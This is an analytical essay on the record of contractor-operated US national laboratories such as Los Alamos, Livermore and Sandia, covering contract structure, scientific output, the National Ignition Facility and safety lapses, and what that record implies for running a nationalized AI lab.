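# The track record of contractor-operated national laboratories, and what it says about a nationalized AI lab

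## How a contractor-operated laboratory works

A government that took over the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, would have to decide who should run the laboratory. It could own the lab and hire an outside organization to run it, as the United States has done for much of its most sensitive research since 1943. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). The government owns the site and equipment, and the contractor runs the work and employs the staff, so the scientists are not federal employees. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, is run this way, as are Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories. At a government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) laboratory, civil servants run the work.

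The Department of Energy is the largest user of the contractor-operated model. A commission that reviewed the department's 17 national laboratories at the direction of Congress counted over 55,000 employees and a combined budget of $14.3 billion in fiscal year 2014 (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015). Contractors run 16 of the 17. Anyone who proposes the same structure for a nationalized AI lab (one the state owns or controls, whoever runs it day to day) is in effect relying on these laboratories' record.

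### One dollar and one decision

Suppose Congress appropriates a dollar for weapons research at Los Alamos. The dollar goes to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the separately organized agency within the Department of Energy that oversees the three weapons laboratories. The NNSA is the laboratory's sponsor, the government body that funds it and sets its mission. The operator, the organization with the contract to run the laboratory, spends the dollar on salaries, equipment and supplies, and the government bears the cost.

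The operator also earns a fee, part of which depends on the sponsor's yearly evaluation. This fee is what the operator can gain or lose from year to year. It comes out of the laboratory's budget, so a larger fee leaves less money for research. According to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the fee at Los Alamos had reached about $60 million a year, when the department was giving the laboratory about $1.7 billion for work involving science and engineering.

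An operator is often a kind of shell company owned by other organizations, called its parents. When the Council wrote, the operator of Los Alamos was a limited liability company owned by the University of California and three industrial firms (Bechtel, Babcock and Wilcox, and URS). In principle, a parent lends the laboratory its management experience and reputation. Glauthier and colleagues complained that the department's contracts did little to involve the parents and left the laboratory's own managers to answer for everything.

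The staff work for the operator, so when a contract changes hands, the scientists stay at the laboratory but get a new employer. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore abruptly went from working for the University of California to working for a company, and the National Research Council found that their retirement and healthcare benefits changed just as abruptly.

The W76 nuclear warhead is an example of how the government and the laboratories divide responsibility. It had an original service life of 20 years, and the government wanted it to last 60. Federal officials were responsible for setting that goal, and Congress for funding it. The government also decided that nobody would explode a warhead underground to check the result. The laboratories' scientists and engineers had to find a way to establish that an aging weapon still works without such a test, and they relied heavily on high-performance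 computing to do it.

The sponsor, based in Washington, oversees the operator through local staff in a site office (now called a field office at the weapons laboratories). These staff make sure that the work is safe, secure, environmentally sound and financially honest. They do not choose the experiments, but they can have a large effect on whether experiments happen on time, because oversight tends to reach small decisions as well as large ones. The National Research Council reported that managers and scientists were spending more and more of their time on administrative detail, including getting approval to work at home, take a laboratory computer off the premises and buy office supplies.

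Liability is harder to assign than ownership or employment. The government bears most of the financial exposure because it owns the site and reimburses the operator's costs. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy explicitly indemnifies its contractors against claims from the public for nuclear accidents. The operator still risks its fee and reputation, and Glauthier and colleagues argued that fees should reflect both financial and reputational risk.

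### The wartime contract

Nobody designed this arrangement as a model. During 1942 the American physicists studying how to build an atomic bomb worked under loose subcontracts at nine institutions, from Cornell to Stanford. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), the official wartime account, records that spreading the work across so many sites seriously hampered even the early measurements and would have made the weapons engineering impossible. By October the project's leaders had decided on a single new laboratory, and in November they chose a ranch school on an isolated mesa as its site.

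In December 1942 the University of California agreed to manage the laboratory, at the insistence of two of its own physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. According to *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the university's officials did not know what the laboratory was for or which state it was in. Their job was to procure supplies, manage employment and buy insurance, so Robert Underhill, the university's finance officer, had to insure the laboratory without knowing its hazards.

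Underhill got the Army to admit in February 1943 that the laboratory was in New Mexico. In November Lawrence told him in private about the bomb. Early in 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent Oppenheimer a list of dangers that Underhill could be told about for insurance purposes: radiation, high explosives, and toxic compounds of uranium and fluorine. Underhill remained the only senior university official who knew the purpose of the project. The public did not learn that the university was the contractor until September 1945.

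Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces the GOCO model to this bargain, in which the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. That is accurate but can overstate the university's role. Oppenheimer had been directing the bomb work since June 1942, months before the contract. The university as an institution supplied a payroll and a purchasing department, and secrecy kept its officers away from the technical work. The success of wartime Los Alamos is therefore good evidence that scientists with a civilian employer can do secret work for the state, but poor evidence that an operator's management skill makes a laboratory succeed, which is a common argument for the model today.

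The university's president, Robert Sproul, also intended its involvement to end with the war. Pelfrey (2018), in *History's Coils*, quotes him saying in 1946 that he would be "very happy" to be rid of bomb making, plutonium and New Mexico. But the university went on to run Los Alamos for almost sixty years without having to compete for the contract.

Congress gave this improvised arrangement a legal form in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It is now called the management and operating contract, and the Department of Energy uses it for running a whole laboratory or plant. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, *Management and Operating Contracts* defines it as an agreement for the operation, maintenance or support, on the government's behalf, of a "Government-owned or -controlled" establishment for research, development, special production or testing. The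 establishment must be wholly or principally devoted to major programs of the agency. Because control is enough, the definition could cover a laboratory on premises that the government does not own, which may be relevant to AI developers that rent their computing.

Under the same rules, the operator may not supervise government personnel, except incidentally while training them. It also may not determine basic government policy or exercise police or regulatory powers, apart from guarding the plant. Its work at the laboratory must be at least substantially separate from its other business. Officials must review each contract at least once every five years and consider whether replacing the contractor would meaningfully improve performance or cost. But according to the regulation, the government's ability to replace a contractor is often limited because the work requires such expertise and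 continuity.

### GOCO and FFRDC are different things

Most of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal status under US procurement rules for long-term research centers that serve a government sponsor. GOCO describes who owns and runs a laboratory, while FFRDC status concerns its relationship with its sponsor and brings privileges and restrictions.

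Los Alamos and the Department of Energy's other contractor-run laboratories are government-owned FFRDCs, but not every FFRDC is government-owned. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) describes FFRDCs in general as government-owned, yet RAND, the policy research organization, and the Aerospace Corporation, which provides engineering support for military space programs, are private nonprofit corporations that operate FFRDCs, and the government owns neither. Government ownership was among the criteria in the 1967 memorandum that gave FFRDCs their name, but the current rule does not require it. MITRE's *FFRDCs*, a primer by a nonprofit that itself operates several centers, describes them as private entities and counts RAND, which the Air Force created in 1947, as the first.

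A site can also be GOCO without being an FFRDC. At the Pantex plant in Texas, contractor employees assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads on government property, but Pantex is a factory and not a research center.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mainly on fossil fuels, is the only GOGO laboratory among the Energy Department's 17. Glauthier and colleagues partly treated it as a control group for the contractor-operated laboratories. They judged that it had not consistently matched the research results of the best laboratories, and they suggested that the department consider handing its research side to a contractor. The comparison is weak because only about 10 percent of the laboratory's funding supported its own research. The rest went to outside recipients or to program management, so its director was mostly running a contracting office. Its poor results might come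 from federal employment rules or from this mixture of tasks, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The commission recommended splitting off the contracting work whether or not the operator changed.

### What FFRDC status gives and what it forbids

In 2021, 12 agencies sponsored 42 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The centers received $15.4 billion in federal research and development money in fiscal year 2020, about a tenth of all such funding. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's purchasing rules), *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, governs their use. It lets an agency use one for a special long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively.

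Unlike an ordinary contractor, the center then gets access to sensitive government data, the proprietary data of other suppliers, and government employees and facilities. In return, it has to work objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. This exchange makes sense for suppliers because a company would be reluctant to show its designs to a laboratory that might bid against it next year.

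A center may therefore not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it may do work for other agencies only where the private sector cannot. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that began in 2025, keeps the substance of these rules under new numbering. It requires the agreement between sponsor and center to bar the center from competing for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. The bar does not cover the center's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. Lockheed Martin, for example, owned the operator of Sandia until 2017 while selling weapons systems to the government, and an AI company running a state laboratory could presumably go on selling its own models. Some sponsors require more separation; the Defense Department, for instance, allows only nonprofits to operate its centers.

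There is a further limit on what a center may make. It may not engage in quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it.

The relationship is meant to be long-term, because continuity attracts good staff and lets them learn the sponsor's needs. An agreement runs for at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it any number of times, after a review each time. The review must cover whether the need still exists, whether other sources could meet it, and whether the center is effective and its management cost-conscious. Renewal can still become routine. The Congressional Research Service noted that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had been operating under the same contract since 1964.

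Sponsors also have a more practical reason to like the status. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's employees, so a center can recruit scientists whom the civil service would struggle to attract. Centers are not completely free of such restrictions, and some people who spoke to the National Research Council said that a recent pay freeze had made recruitment at the weapons laboratories somewhat harder.

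### "What" and "how"

In theory, the government decides "what" a laboratory does, including its goals, programs and money, while the operator and the laboratory decide "how", including the methods, people and day-to-day management. Glauthier and colleagues, who state the principle in these terms, say the department's role is "direction" rather than "management", and that its oversight should be in proportion to risk. When the division works, in their view, the operator is free to apply its best practices and federal officials are free to think about policy.

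Leaving the "how" to the contractor is more a principle of good conduct than a legal requirement. The purchasing rules require contracting officers to make sure that a management and operating contract gives the government "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions if necessary. The sponsor can therefore intervene in how the work is done whenever it thinks it must, and it usually comes to think so after an accident or the loss of a document.

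Some matters, such as security, involve both what the government requires and how the scientists do their work. In 1943 the normal military practice was to let each worker see only the information needed for the task at hand, while the scientists held that they needed free discussion inside the laboratory to solve the problem in time. Hawkins treats this as a plain conflict between scientific and military requirements. Seventy years later, the government and the laboratories still described their relationship in incompatible ways. NNSA officials told the National Research Council that they managed with "eyes on and hands off", while laboratory staff said the partnership had turned into an ordinary contract in which the government specified tasks.

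Supporters of contractor operation make four claims, which the history of the laboratories can test. The first is that it produces good science, because an outside employer can recruit and keep exceptionally skilled staff. The second is that it controls cost, because the operator brings the business practices of a well-run firm or university and the sponsor pays only what is reasonable. The third is that dangerous and secret work stays safe and secure when an experienced operator manages it under federal oversight. The fourth is that it lets the laboratories work quickly. The purchasing rules call for a "quick response capability", and Sandia National Laboratories, which has an interest in the matter, credits the model with letting private-sector processes run without "bureaucratic restrictions".

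## What the laboratories have produced, and how output is measured

The Department of Energy's laboratories have produced a great deal of science, and supporters of contractor operation rely heavily on that record. But each measure of the output leaves out something important, and none shows by itself that the contractors deserve the credit.

### Papers, prizes and users

Most of the totals in circulation come from the laboratories themselves. The National Laboratory Directors' Council's *Value of the DOE National Laboratories* (2020) counts more than 14,000 scientific papers a year. It also counts 456 papers since 2019 that the citation database Web of Science lists as highly cited, which generally means the top 1 percent for their field and year. At 14,000 papers a year, the laboratories would have published about 25,000 in 2019 and most of 2020, and about 250 of those would be highly cited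 if the laboratories were average. They therefore seem to have done nearly twice as well as average. This isn't evidence that they do better than leading research universities, which compete for the same scientists and also beat the average.

Counting papers also misses most secret work. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) reports that in 1995 national security accounted for 62 percent of research and development at Livermore, 76 percent at Los Alamos and 77 percent at Sandia. A weapons designer may do excellent work for decades and publish little of it. A nationalized AI lab that kept its methods secret would be just as hard to judge by its papers.

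The directors' council also claims 118 Nobel Prizes. A Nobel Prize is good evidence that somebody did outstanding work, but it usually comes too late to show how a laboratory is doing now. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan of Los Alamos detected the neutrino in 1956, and Reines received the prize for it in 1995, two decades after Cowan's death. The total depends on what counts as a laboratory's prize, since a laureate may have done the winning work there, used one of its machines or taken a job there later.

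The R&D 100 Awards are more up to date. Judges choose 100 new technologies each year for the trade magazine R&D World. *Presenting the 2026 R&D 100 Awards Winners* (Buntz, 2026) reported that national laboratories were the main submitting organization for 51 of the winners and companies for 21. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had 18 winners. The awards capture practical inventions that a list of papers would miss. But organizations submit their own entries, and a company already selling its invention may have less use for an award than a laboratory that has to impress Congress.

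Award totals also depend on the counting rules. For 2025, R&D World credited Oak Ridge with 17 wins, while Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL wins 20 R&D 100 Awards* adds three technologies that the laboratory helped others develop. The magazine put the national laboratories' share that year at 41 percent, but that figure apparently includes MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works for the Defense Department.

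Many of the laboratories also run facilities for outside scientists, such as particle accelerators, x-ray sources and supercomputers. According to the National Laboratory Directors' Council, about 40,000 people used them in 2019. Forty-one Fortune 500 companies used facilities run by the Office of Science, the part of the department that oversees ten mostly civilian laboratories. User numbers measure the use of a service that few universities or companies could afford to provide. However, access is free for researchers who do not keep their results proprietary, so high demand is not surprising. The numbers also don't show whether the research was good, or whether another operator would have kept the machines running for more hours.

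The sponsor mainly pays for a mission. At the weapons laboratories, this means keeping nuclear warheads reliable without exploding them, as in the W76 life extension. Success at this matters more than any number of papers, but outsiders can hardly check it, because the main evidence that an aging warhead would work is the judgment of the laboratories that look after it. Emergency responses are easier to observe. The directors' council says that laboratory staff were on the ground within 24 hours of events such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. This is useful evidence of readiness, but it comes from the laboratories and shows little about how much the staff helped.

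### Patents and licenses

Economists have mostly studied patents, because the records are public and go back decades. Later patents also cite earlier ones, which gives a rough measure of an invention's importance.

Before 1980 the government seldom let a laboratory's operator own an invention or grant one company the exclusive right to use it. Congress changed this in a series of laws passed between 1980 and 1989, which also made transferring technology to industry a goal of every federal laboratory and eventually let contractor-operated laboratories sign joint research agreements with companies. Government reviews and press accounts generally described the results as disappointing.

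Jaffe and Lerner tested this view on 23 research centers that the Energy Department owned between 1977 and 1997. They started from a department database of 6,479 patents and matched 3,185 to particular laboratories. They used another 1,771 only in the totals and dropped the rest, which they could not trace to laboratory research.

The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, while their research spending fell from $5.0 billion to $4.3 billion in constant dollars. In the early 1980s they produced far fewer patents per research dollar than universities, but by 1993 they had caught up. The comparison somewhat overstates the laboratories' relative performance because universities do more basic research, which is less likely to lead to patents.

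A laboratory can easily raise its patent count by filing applications for weaker inventions, and universities seem to have done this. University patents were cited much more often than other patents before about 1985, but this advantage was gone by the late 1980s. Laboratory patents had always been cited slightly less than average, but their citation rate held steady or rose a little as their number grew, so the increase doesn't seem to have come from patenting weaker inventions.

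Jaffe and Lerner concluded that the contractor-operated model "may be far more credible than critics have suggested", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that contractor-operated laboratories respond to rules and incentives. Contractors ran these laboratories both before and after the reforms, and patenting rose sharply only around 1987, when the department began to take the new laws seriously. *Public science and public innovation* (2011), a later study of patenting at the national laboratories, likewise credits the financial incentives that came with a 1986 law and the resources that laboratories devoted to technology transfer. Jaffe and Lerner's sample had no government-operated laboratories, so it can't show whether contractor-operated ones respond better.

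Licenses are a better sign than patents that somebody wants an invention, and by that measure the laboratories looked worse in the 1990s. In 1997 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology earned $21.2 million from licenses and the 13 leading centers earned $7.5 million, although MIT had less than 12 percent of their research spending. Some of the gap reflects age, since license income often comes from inventions a decade old or more. The law also contributed, because universities automatically owned their inventions, while Livermore's staff had to ask the department to give up its rights case by case.

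The ranking depends on the measure. The American Action Forum, a think tank, estimates that the laboratories spend about $7.6 million on research for each patent, almost twice the $4 million spent elsewhere. But it also estimates that they spend $16.4 million for each license that earns revenue, about a quarter of the $63.9 million spent elsewhere. Neither ratio is a good measure of a laboratory whose main job is to design warheads or run an accelerator.

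The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory shows how far a measured output can drift from what the sponsor wants. When the laboratory's contract came up in 1994, the department made clear that technology transfer would weigh heavily in its choice of operator. The winner, a consortium led by Lockheed, agreed to give up several million dollars in fees in exchange for a share of the license revenue, starting at 20 percent. It hired people with sales experience and helped researchers start companies. License revenue rose from $7,000 in 1992 to $343,000 in 1997, and Idaho produced 7 of the 19 new companies that came out of the department's centers that year.

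By then Lockheed had earned only about $130,000 from its share, a small fraction of the fees it had given up. In 1998 the department praised Lockheed's technology transfer but decided to rebid the contract because of concerns about worker safety and a cleanup project that the company had not carried out at the agreed price.

### Universities and companies as operators

In a simple comparison, Jaffe and Lerner found that university-run laboratories had almost twice as many patents as other laboratories of similar size and mission. This might be because university licensing offices helped the laboratories, as the University of California's office informally helped Livermore's staff. But the laboratories differed in many other ways, including some that the economists could not measure.

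The usual remedy is to compare each laboratory with itself over time, which cancels out its permanent features. Here that would also cancel out the type of operator, which the study treated as permanent. Jaffe and Lerner instead estimated each laboratory's lasting advantage in patenting and checked whether university-run laboratories tended to have a larger one. They did, but with only 17 laboratories the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. In their conclusion, Jaffe and Lerner describe the benefit of a university connection as confirmed, which is stronger than these results allow. Elsewhere in the paper they say that they cannot confirm the direction of causality.

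Patents from the two years before and after a laboratory's contract changed hands attracted at least one more citation than expected. This result rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the effect shrank and lost its statistical significance once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between laboratories. Even if the effect is real, it may not mean the new operator is better than the old one, because people might work harder for a while when management is paying attention.

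More recent work examines how laboratories affected the places around them. The government chose most of the early sites for secrecy and security, often in remote areas with little research, so the laboratories probably contributed to those areas' later growth. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes*, Helper, Makan and Shoag (2026) compared counties that got a laboratory with control counties, including sites that had narrowly lost. In the laboratory counties, inventors outside the laboratory went on to patent more and increasingly worked in the laboratory's fields.

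The same economists compared types of operator in a second paper, *Local Returns to Federal Innovation Investment* (2026). For each county they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other counties that stands in for what would have happened without the laboratory. They then divided the extra patents by the laboratory's budget. Their headline result is that university-affiliated laboratories generated roughly 2.6 times as much local benefit per dollar as privately operated ones. The gap was small at first and grew:

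| Extra local patents per $1 million of laboratory budget | 1957 | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five university-operated laboratories | 0.57 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Three privately operated laboratories | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

This is weaker evidence for university operation than it looks, because 182 of the university group's roughly 215 extra patents in 1970 came from the county around Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The private group consisted of Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Pacific Northwest, all in much more isolated places. Neither group included any of the three weapons laboratories, but Helper and colleagues mention Los Alamos, which a university ran throughout the period, as a laboratory with modest local effects. Remoteness and secrecy may therefore explain as much of the difference in local effects as the operator does.

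Universities might still be better at spreading knowledge, since they encourage publication and exchange staff and students with the laboratory. Helper and colleagues think this is the likely mechanism. But spreading knowledge is different from doing better research, and a sponsor that wants secrecy might regard its spread to nearby firms as a failure.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore is probably the best example of how much a verdict on a laboratory can depend on when it is made. The facility, which is as big as a football stadium, focuses 192 laser beams on a target holding a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel, compressing and heating the fuel until the nuclei fuse. The government wanted it mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without exploding any. Its most famous goal was ignition, which usually means that the fusion reaction releases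 more energy than the lasers deliver to the target.

When construction of the National Ignition Facility began in 1997, the Energy Department expected it to cost about $1.2 billion, or about $2.1 billion with the supporting research, and to be finished in 2002 or 2003. By 2000 the expected cost had risen by more than $1 billion and the completion date had slipped to 2008. Congress's auditors blamed poor management by the laboratory and poor oversight by the department. The laboratory finished the facility in March 2009. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* puts the cost at $3.5 billion. If that includes the supporting research, it is about two-thirds more than the original $2.1 billion estimate.

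The laboratory then ran a campaign to reach ignition by the end of September 2012 and failed. Anyone judging the facility then would have seen a project that was late, well over budget and unable to achieve the ignition it was named for.

Progress over the next few years was hard to interpret. Early in 2014 the laboratory's physicists formally reported that fusion reactions were putting energy back into the fuel. Popular Science's *National Ignition Facility Announces Record Amount Of Fusion Energy* said that nobody had done this before, but that it was hard to know how close the results brought anyone to practical fusion power. Four years later the facility's record was still only about 0.05 megajoules (MJ), a few percent of the energy the lasers delivered. A reviewer in 2018 could reasonably have recommended spending the money on something else.

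In August 2021 a shot produced more than 1.3 MJ, about 25 times the 2018 record. The laboratory claimed only to have reached the threshold of ignition (Hall 2021, *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition*). Ignition came on December 5, 2022, ten years after the deadline. According to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*, the lasers delivered 2.05 MJ to the target and the fusion reaction released 3.15 MJ. This was a scientific first, but not a net energy gain for the facility as a whole, because the lasers draw roughly 300 MJ of electricity for each shot.

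The best result since then came on April 7, 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) reports 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of about four. The same target design had produced only 5 MJ in February, so the record does not show that the design performs reliably. The laboratory credits the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

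Since the record shot, debris has damaged the facility's optics, and by February 2026 the laboratory had temporarily limited the lasers to 1.9 MJ, less than that shot had used. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, blames late maintenance funding, though as the facility's director he has an interest in that explanation. He planned to restore 2.05 MJ in the last quarter of fiscal year 2026 and to finish all the refurbishment by 2031, if the money came. He also reported that the facility had used ignition for the first time to help certify a new warhead, the W87-1, which is closer to the purpose the government paid for. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile* (2026) announced approval of a more powerful laser, which Brunton expects to be running in 2032 with enough funding.

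The project overran and the laboratory missed its deadline, so the 2012 critics may have been right about the management despite the later success. That success does show that a sponsor who judges difficult research after three years can easily give up too soon. But a sponsor who waits indefinitely can never conclude that a project has failed, and a laboratory's supporters will naturally prefer to end their account with a success.

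### The attribution problem

It is also hard to say which operator deserves the credit or the blame for the National Ignition Facility. The University of California ran Livermore during the design, the overrun and most of the construction. A company that the university partly owned took over in 2007 and was in charge for both the missed deadline and the eventual ignition. The company has a far better record on fusion output, but it inherited a nearly finished machine and most of the people who knew how to use it, and it then had 15 years to learn from failed shots.

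The same problem affects the laboratories' record as a whole. They have had enormous budgets for eighty years. They also have machines that hardly anyone else could build, as the directors' council emphasizes, and talented scientists come partly to use them. Any competent organization with those advantages would probably produce many papers and some Nobel Prizes. Federal employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government-operated laboratory, for example, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1997, 2001, 2005 and 2012.

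The economic studies don't isolate the effect of contractor management. Comparing a laboratory's county with a runner-up site shows what a laboratory adds compared with no laboratory, but not what the same laboratory would have done under civil servants. A fair test would need two laboratories with similar budgets, equipment, staff and missions, one run by a contractor and one by the government. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is run by the government, but its work is too different for this comparison.

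The output record shows that contractors can run secret or very expensive research well enough to get first-rate results. It is much weaker evidence that contractor operation is the reason for those results. Better evidence might come from laboratories that changed operators, because the site, the machines and most of the staff stayed the same.

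## Safety and security failures at Los Alamos under three operators

Los Alamos has changed operators twice. The University of California ran it alone until June 2006. Los Alamos National Security, a company that the university owned with three industrial firms, then ran it until late 2018, and Triad National Security has run it since. If bad operators caused the laboratory's accidents and security lapses, the record should have changed with the operator, whereas failures caused by the hazardous work should have recurred under all three. The university has been part of every operator, which weakens the comparison. It is a parent of Triad, along with Texas A&M University and the research nonprofit Battelle.

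### The University of California, to 2006

The laboratory's series of public security scandals began in 1999 with Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who worked on weapons codes. *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts that he had copied classified files from secure computers onto unmarked portable media and taken them out of authorized work areas. The government suspected him of giving warhead secrets to China but never charged him with doing so, and prosecutors instead indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for his treatment. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

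The inquiries mostly blamed the government. A presidential advisory board concluded that the Energy Department's bureaucracy could not reform its own security, and this finding helped persuade Congress to create the NNSA. A Justice Department review criticized the investigators for focusing on Lee too early.

In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapon design information disappeared from a vault. They belonged to a team that responds to nuclear emergencies. Staff waited more than three weeks to tell the Energy Department. The drives later turned up behind a photocopier, in an area already searched, and investigators found no sign of spying. Two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, reviewed the case for the energy secretary and described a demoralized staff and confused lines of responsibility for security.

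The shutdown of 2004 cost far more than either case. On July 7 staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both incidents employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16 the director stopped all but the most critical work. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), low-risk activities such as office work resumed by mid-August, but most of the hazardous ones resumed between October and the following February. The shutdown officially ended in May 2005. Meanwhile, the laboratory's reviews found more than 3,400 safety and security problems.

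The disks had never existed. Employees had entered inventory numbers for disks they expected to make and later falsified the records to hide the mistake. In a memo that The Spokesman-Review quoted, the deputy energy secretary called the trouble with classified material "a symptom of a much broader disease of failure to follow procedures".

Nobody knows exactly what the shutdown cost. The laboratory had no accounting codes for the hours spent on it, so it estimated $121 million from how long each activity had stopped. This left out support staff who were back at work while the scientists they supported were still waiting. Including them would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. The NNSA's estimate of $370 million was an upper limit, because it treated a whole unit as idle until its last activity had restarted. The true cost is probably between the laboratory's estimate and the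 NNSA's.

The government paid nearly all of the shutdown's cost, because the contract reimbursed reasonable costs and allowed shutdowns for safety. The NNSA disputed only $14.3 million. It also cut the university's fee from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, which CBS News described as the largest fee reduction ever for a national laboratory. Even if the university had lost the whole dispute, its total loss, including the fee cut, would have been about $20 million, a sixth of the lowest estimate of the shutdown's cost.

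The delays were mostly temporary. A machine that x-rays mock weapons as they implode fell six months behind schedule. The laboratory also cut the number of plutonium heaters it would make for a NASA probe to Pluto from 36 to 23. It had already halved the number after a contamination accident in 2003. Program managers told GAO that almost all the delayed work had recovered by the end of September 2005, though they had an interest in reporting a recovery.

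It is harder to say whether the university was to blame. Reportable incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year before the shutdown. The head of the NNSA's site office said the laboratory's safety practices were ten years behind those of other Energy Department sites. Laboratory officials blamed a long-standing attitude among staff that safety precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary.

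Some scientists disagreed. Brad Holian, a Los Alamos physicist, told the American Physical Society (APS 2006) that other major laboratories had similar levels of safety and security. Two work stoppages elsewhere partly support his claim. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center stopped work for about five months after an electrical injury in October 2004, and Livermore stopped work in its plutonium building in January 2005. But the University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore, so only the Stanford case is evidence about another operator.

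The department had by then decided to open the Los Alamos contract to bids, and the last big security case involved both the old and new operators. In October 2006, four months after the new company took over, police searching a contract worker's home found classified information on a USB drive and on paper. The department's inspector general found that the laboratory had failed to disable computer ports that make such copying easy. Fox News (2015) reported that the material ran to more than 1,000 pages, and that the NNSA fined the university $3 million and settled for $2.8 million. The new operator got a much smaller fine. The NNSA evidently held the university responsible for the weaknesses, even though the company was in charge when police found the files.

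### Los Alamos National Security, 2006 to 2018

The new company inherited those weaknesses and was slow to fix some of them. In 2007 the inspector general found that the laboratory was still not tracking all of its roughly 60,000 classified weapon parts. GAO reported a year later that the laboratory stored some of the parts in unapproved containers and could not reliably check whether it had corrected known problems. Two years is a short time to reform a laboratory of 13,000 people, so this is only weak evidence against the company.

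The lab's most serious failures involved plutonium. If too much plutonium sits too close together, it can start a chain reaction and release a burst of radiation that kills anyone nearby. Engineers prevent this by limiting how much material workers may put in one place and how closely they may space it. In August 2011, technicians at the plutonium facility broke these limits by lining up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them. A supervisor noticed and had them move the rods apart by hand, when they should have left the room. Hands reflect neutrons back into the metal and can help start the reaction.

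No chain reaction occurred and nobody was hurt. But the photograph was one of several lapses in criticality safety, and the laboratory was also losing the specialists who calculate the limits. In June 2013 the director, Charles McMillan, paused the facility's main work. The laboratory restarted operations a few at a time over several years.

Los Alamos paused work in 2013 because of real weaknesses in nuclear safety, whereas the 2004 shutdown began with a security scare about disks that did not exist. The pause could be evidence that the operator was bad, because it had let its safety staff dwindle, or that it was responsible, because it stopped work before anyone died.

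### The drum that burst

The laboratory's most expensive accident happened some 300 miles away at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed in southeastern New Mexico where the government buries waste contaminated with plutonium.

The waste was nitrate salt left over from decades of plutonium processing at Los Alamos. After a 2011 wildfire came close to the laboratory's above-ground drums, the laboratory agreed with the state to remove 3,706 cubic meters of waste by June 2014. The repository does not accept free liquid, so workers first had to open the drums and soak up any they found.

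Nitrate salts are oxidizers, which supply oxygen to anything that burns. The laboratory's specialists therefore recommended an inorganic absorbent that cannot act as a fuel, such as cat litter made of clay or the mineral zeolite. But when the laboratory revised its written procedure in 2012, it specified an organic absorbent, and no reviewer caught the error. Workers followed the procedure and used cat litter made from wheat. They also added an organic liquid to neutralize acid in the waste. Each drum treated this way held an oxidizer mixed with fuel.

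In December 2013, workers packed the drum that later burst, and it went underground at the end of January. The mixture inside reacted slowly, producing heat faster than it could escape. The trapped heat sped up the reaction, which produced more heat and gas. Late on February 14, 2014, the pressure forced the lid open and threw radioactive material into the repository's air. An air monitor detected it and the ventilation system switched to filters, but a small amount leaked past them to the surface. Nobody was underground. The release contaminated 21 workers with low levels of radioactivity, according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster. A technical team appointed by the department was certain that a heat-producing reaction had occurred but could not determine its exact cause. The arrangement of materials in the drum probably also played a role.

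The repository took no more waste until January 2017. This held up cleanup at other nuclear sites, which had nowhere to send their drums. In its recovery plan, the department estimated that reopening would cost $242 million, not counting a new permanent ventilation system. GAO later found that the department had exceeded this estimate by about $64 million. The department also settled New Mexico's claims over the accident for about $74 million.

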